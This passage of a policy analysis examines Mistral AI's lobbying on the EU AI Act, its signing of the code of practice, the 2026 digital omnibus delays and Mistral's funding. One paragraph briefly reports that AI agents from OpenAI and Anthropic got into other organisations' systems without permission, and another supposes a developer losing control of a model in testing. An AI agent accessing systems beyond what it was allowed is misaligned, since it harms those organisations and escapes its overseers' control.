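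If that is right, a clock-stop would reward the people who caused the problem and give them a reason to work slowly next time. But some companies waiting for a standard may have had no seat on the committee writing it, and they face the same uncertainty no matter who was slow. The charge also fits the code of practice less well. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders. EDRi and its allies complained of industry influence there too, but influencing a text is different from delaying it. Mensch told TIME in 2024 that Mistral itself had been asked to contribute to the technical specifications.

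Late guidance is an even weaker argument for the pause's second purpose, simplifying the rules, because the remedy for missing guidance is to publish it. The best argument for combining a delay with simplification is that companies should not have to build compliance systems for rules that will change a year later. That worry was reasonable, since the Commission had already announced a review of its digital laws. But a pause during which everything is open to change also leaves companies unsure what they are preparing for, and the signatories were complaining about uncertainty.

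EDRi and the other groups feared that simplification would turn into deregulation. They pointed to the Commission's first omnibus, on corporate sustainability. In their view, it had weakened the laws it was meant to simplify, and its procedure had led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry. They wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before anyone changed the Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, took a position between those in the two letters. He found a delay acceptable but warned that a long one would deprive the law "of the momentum it needs to work".

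Mensch's own statements are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the request, at least for Mistral's own duties. He had said in May 2024 that the company already met the requirements. Mistral may have had real doubts about the training-data summary or about what an unpublished code would contain, and its customers may have needed the time more than it did. But none of this explains why a developer that already documented and tested its models needed the legal duty to do so postponed until August 2027.

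### Signing the code a week later

Mistral had agreed to sign the code by 11 July, eight days after the letter appeared and one day after the code was published. That day, MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described OpenAI as the second leading AI company to agree to sign, after Mistral. On 1 August, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first official list of 26 signatories, which included Mistral.

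The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral as a signatory to all three. The only partial signatory it notes is Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, but Mistral did not admit to having such a model by signing. Pleias, a French developer of much smaller models, also signed.

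Signing the code was consistent with signing the letter. The letter was about what the law should be, but the duties were going to apply on 2 August regardless, and the code offered the simplest way to show compliance. Google also signed the code, while writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", which does not prove that a company complies.

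But Mistral did have a choice. Meta refused to sign and said it would find its own way to comply, and xAI left out the chapters it disliked. Mistral signed all three chapters within a day or so of the final text's release. This suggests that it had needed the document rather than two years to carry it out. Black Forest Labs is the only other company that signed both the letter and the code. The code was irrelevant to most of the letter's other signatories because they don't develop general-purpose models, and its publication didn't provide the standards they were waiting for.

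## What the digital omnibus delayed, and what Mistral stood to gain

In "Stop the Clock", companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and for GPAI developers. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by sixteen months for listed uses such as hiring and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. It did not change the starting date for GPAI developers, so Mistral gained no time for its own models.

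The change came through the digital omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the part that amends the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The dates in the regulation that the European Union published compare with the letter as follows:

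| Rules | Original date | Date requested in the letter | Date now in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | None given | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for GPAI developers | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |
| Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | None given | 2 August 2026 (unchanged) |

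In the passage that Out-Law News quoted, the signatories mentioned only the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and gave no date for AI in products. A two-year delay for products would have lasted until August 2029.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI developers therefore began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission had spent the previous year collecting information from developers of the most advanced models and discussing with them how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

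A few other amendments affect Mistral directly. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The omnibus gave systems already on the market four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026. If Mistral sells a high-risk system that runs on its own model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, it will now usually answer to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The omnibus also extends some reliefs for small companies to "small mid-caps", but Mistral has about 1,000 employees and the limit for that category is 750.

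### How a moving start date became a fixed one

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, tied the delay to technical standards instead of setting a fixed pause. The high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards, or substitutes such as its own guidelines, were available. Companies would then have had six months to prepare for the listed uses and twelve months for products. If the standards never came, the duties would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

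For example, if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards for hiring tools were ready, the duties for those tools would have applied from July 2027, a delay of eleven months instead of sixteen.

In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported definite deadlines. The final law gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered, but it dropped the link to standards, so the duties will start on the fixed dates even if the standards are still missing.

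Denmark had foreseen this problem and asked for guidance to be issued at least six months before the duties began. The law guarantees less time in at least one case. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to explain how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, three months before the duties start for listed uses.

There is no good evidence that the letter caused the delay, despite the suggestive timing. A month before the letter, the Commission had said it was open to a pause, and Poland and the Czech government were already pressing for one. To justify the delay, the Commission's proposal cited the late standards, the slow appointment of national authorities, and consultations that had drawn 718 responses in one round and 513 in another. The letter may have added to the pressure, but its request on GPAI duties, which mattered most to Mistral as a model developer,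 failed.

### Whether the delay was justified

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU accepted the Commission's reasons. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The late national preparations are a better argument for delay than the late standards. A manufacturer can try to comply without a standard, but it can't get a required outside certificate until a government has approved someone to issue it. This argument applies mainly to products, because biometric systems are the only listed use that may need an outside assessor.

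Nobody measured the costs and benefits of different delays. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million, but it did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and offered no options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for the start dates, because delays of six months, sixteen months and two years would have had quite different effects. EDRi and its allies had asked for an impact assessment in July 2025.

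EDRi and the other opponents of delay also warned that it would weaken accountability and the protection of people's rights. Any such effect would last beyond the new start dates, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. By moving the start date, the omnibus moved the cut-off for this exemption, so systems released during the delay are exempt too.

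Suppose the recruitment firm launches its ranking tool in November 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Now the firm can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties as long as the design stays much the same. Software changes often, so many tools will lose the exemption fairly soon, but a machine can stay in production unchanged for ten years. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

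The legislators could have avoided this by moving the start date and leaving the cut-off for older systems at August 2026. Companies would still have had extra time, but any system they launched during the delay would have had to comply once it ended.

### What Mistral asked for in April 2026

While the omnibus was still under negotiation, Mistral published its own programme, *European AI: a playbook to own it*. Mensch presented the white paper in Brussels on 7 April, according to *Can Europe have its AI moment?* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2026). Most of it is about talent, capital and public purchasing, but in one measure, on digital regulation, Mistral asked the EU to make standards, guidelines and implementing acts "a prerequisite for the application of new rules".

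Mistral's rule is closer to the Commission's November proposal than to the two-year pause in the letter. A two-year pause gives companies a fixed date, even if the guidance isn't ready by then. Under Mistral's rule, the duties would start only once the guidance was ready, so companies wouldn't know the date in advance.

Mistral's proposal also set no final date, a weakness the Commission's version avoided. The duties would not apply until the standards were ready, even if that took ten years, so companies that help write the standards would have more reason to delay.

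Mistral's proposed rule would have made little difference to its existing duties because it was about new rules. By April 2026, the GPAI duties had applied for eight months and the code of practice had been out for nine. Mistral did not repeat the request to suspend those duties in its measure on regulation, but others in the industry were still asking for this. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a pause of the whole Act, including the GPAI duties, until at least August 2028.

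Mistral also wanted the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for GPAI models. The Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, so Mistral may have wanted a different test, a higher number or a clearer explanation of how to contest the presumption of systemic risk. The choice matters a great deal to Mistral because Large 4, which it released six months later, probably exceeds the current threshold. The omnibus did not change the threshold.

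Mistral also asked for access to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under an authority's supervision before they have to meet every rule. It wanted GPAI developers to be able to use EU-level sandboxes, including for products that are not high-risk. The omnibus partly grants this by allowing the AI Office to set up a sandbox for AI systems that run on their maker's own model. That would suit a Mistral chatbot or hiring tool, but smaller companies get priority.

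Mistral's proposals on public purchasing could be worth much more to it. The company wanted EU institutions to use European AI unless no viable European product existed, and to spend at least €20 million a year on it. It also proposed that public procurement favor European-controlled suppliers in strategic sectors, and estimated the public procurement market at €2 trillion a year.

To count as European under this proposal, a company would need its seat and substantial operations in the EU, and no investor from outside the EU could have decisive control. Foreign capital alone would not disqualify it. That suits Mistral, which has raised a lot of money from American and Asian investors but would qualify as long as none of them has decisive control.

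Mistral also proposed requiring AI companies with annual revenues above €500 million to publish independently checked reports on the environmental impact of their systems before they could bid for public contracts. Mensch had opposed tiered rules in 2023, when the upper tier would have covered the models Mistral hoped to build, but this revenue threshold would have applied to Mistral's biggest competitors first.

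### Mensch and the American calls for regulation

In 2026 some American AI companies were themselves calling for stricter rules. On 10 June franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch was denouncing their "marketing of fear". In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. According to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026), Mistral accused some companies on 15 September of using the moment to strengthen their market position.

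Two weeks later Mensch went further, telling CNBC that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety standards, and AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mensch said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them. He also said that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for their agents and has no plans to slow down.

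Mensch's charge of self-interest repeats his 2023 argument that heavy rules favour established companies, and it is reasonable but incomplete. Mistral also has something to gain, since it is behind and wants to catch up. Neither side's interest shows whether the rules are needed.

The charge of negligence is also hard to reconcile with his older view that the law should regulate products and not models. If a developer loses control of a model during internal testing, product law and customer pressure have no effect, because there is no product or customer. Rules for model developers, such as the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, can at least apply in such a case.

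Mensch aimed these remarks at American companies and the American debate, so they are poor evidence of what he thought about the AI Act. He and Mistral had addressed the Act in the spring. Mistral wrote in the white paper that overlapping European laws risked stifling investment, and Mensch told the French parliamentary inquiry in May that compliance was doable for a company of Mistral's size.

### Money, owners and larger models

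Mistral's finances improved considerably between the letter and the omnibus. In September 2025, two months after the letter, ASML, a Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%. This was the largest part of a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $400 million, about twenty times that of a year earlier.

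In September 2026, Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) put the valuation at more than €21 billion, an increase of about 80% in a year. The French state has an indirect stake through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which has backed Mistral since 2023. Mensch told CNBC that the company was raising capital to train "bigger and more powerful models", and Large 4, with a trillion parameters, followed in October.

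Some who signed the letter with Mensch had a financial reason to want Mistral to do well. General Catalyst, which BeBeez credits with bringing the coalition together, had led Mistral's funding round in June 2024. ASML signed in July 2025 and became a major shareholder that September. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, the chief executive of the French health insurer Alan, had advised Mistral's founders from the start, a role that usually comes with shares.

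These ties made the letter a somewhat less independent appeal from across European industry than it appeared, but they involve three of its 58 signatories. Airbus, Lufthansa and most of the others had their own reasons to want more time, because the high-risk duties would apply to them.

### How well Mistral's interests explain the letter

The GPAI pause Mistral asked for would have postponed the duties to August 2027, and Mistral could have released Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Large 4 before the duties applied. The benefit would have been greatest for Large 4 if, as seems likely, it belongs to the systemic-risk tier. Mistral was planning to train larger models, so it had good reason to want those duties delayed.

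The direct savings would have been fairly small, though. Mistral's five compliance staff deal with several laws besides the AI Act, and the €15 million maximum fine for smaller developers is 0.5% of what Mistral raised in September 2026. Legal uncertainty, a delayed release or an order to withdraw a model could cost much more, but those costs are harder to estimate.

If Mistral's main aim had been to avoid the GPAI duties, we would also expect it to have kept trying. Instead, it signed the full code of practice about a week after the letter, and by April 2026 it was asking for clearer rules rather than another pause of its own duties. A company could still ask for such a pause, as the unsigned paper in the German register shows.

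The interests of Mistral's customers may explain the letter better. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) describes Mistral as focused on large companies and public bodies, which run its models on their own infrastructure. A bank that wants to use AI for credit decisions may buy sooner if the high-risk duties apply later. The letter also put Mensch alongside the heads of dozens of large European companies, the kind of customers Mistral wants.

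However, the same customers may also make the law useful to Mistral. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* argues that the company has moved from competing directly with OpenAI to selling European digital sovereignty, or control over one's data and technology without dependence on foreign suppliers. Customers who pay for that tend to care about legal certainty. These customers should also put their suppliers under the "second order pressure" that Mensch had predicted, which would favour a developer with good documentation, but only once the high-risk duties, which the EU has postponed, apply.

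The AI Act gives Mistral less of an advantage than this suggests, because it also applies to American companies selling in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside Mistral as signatories of the code. A customer who only wants a supplier that has promised to follow the rules can choose any of them. Mistral can also offer European control and models that customers run themselves, but those would be selling points even without the Act. The European preference in public purchasing would reward that control, so it is a more valuable request for Mistral than a delay to duties it was already preparing to meet.
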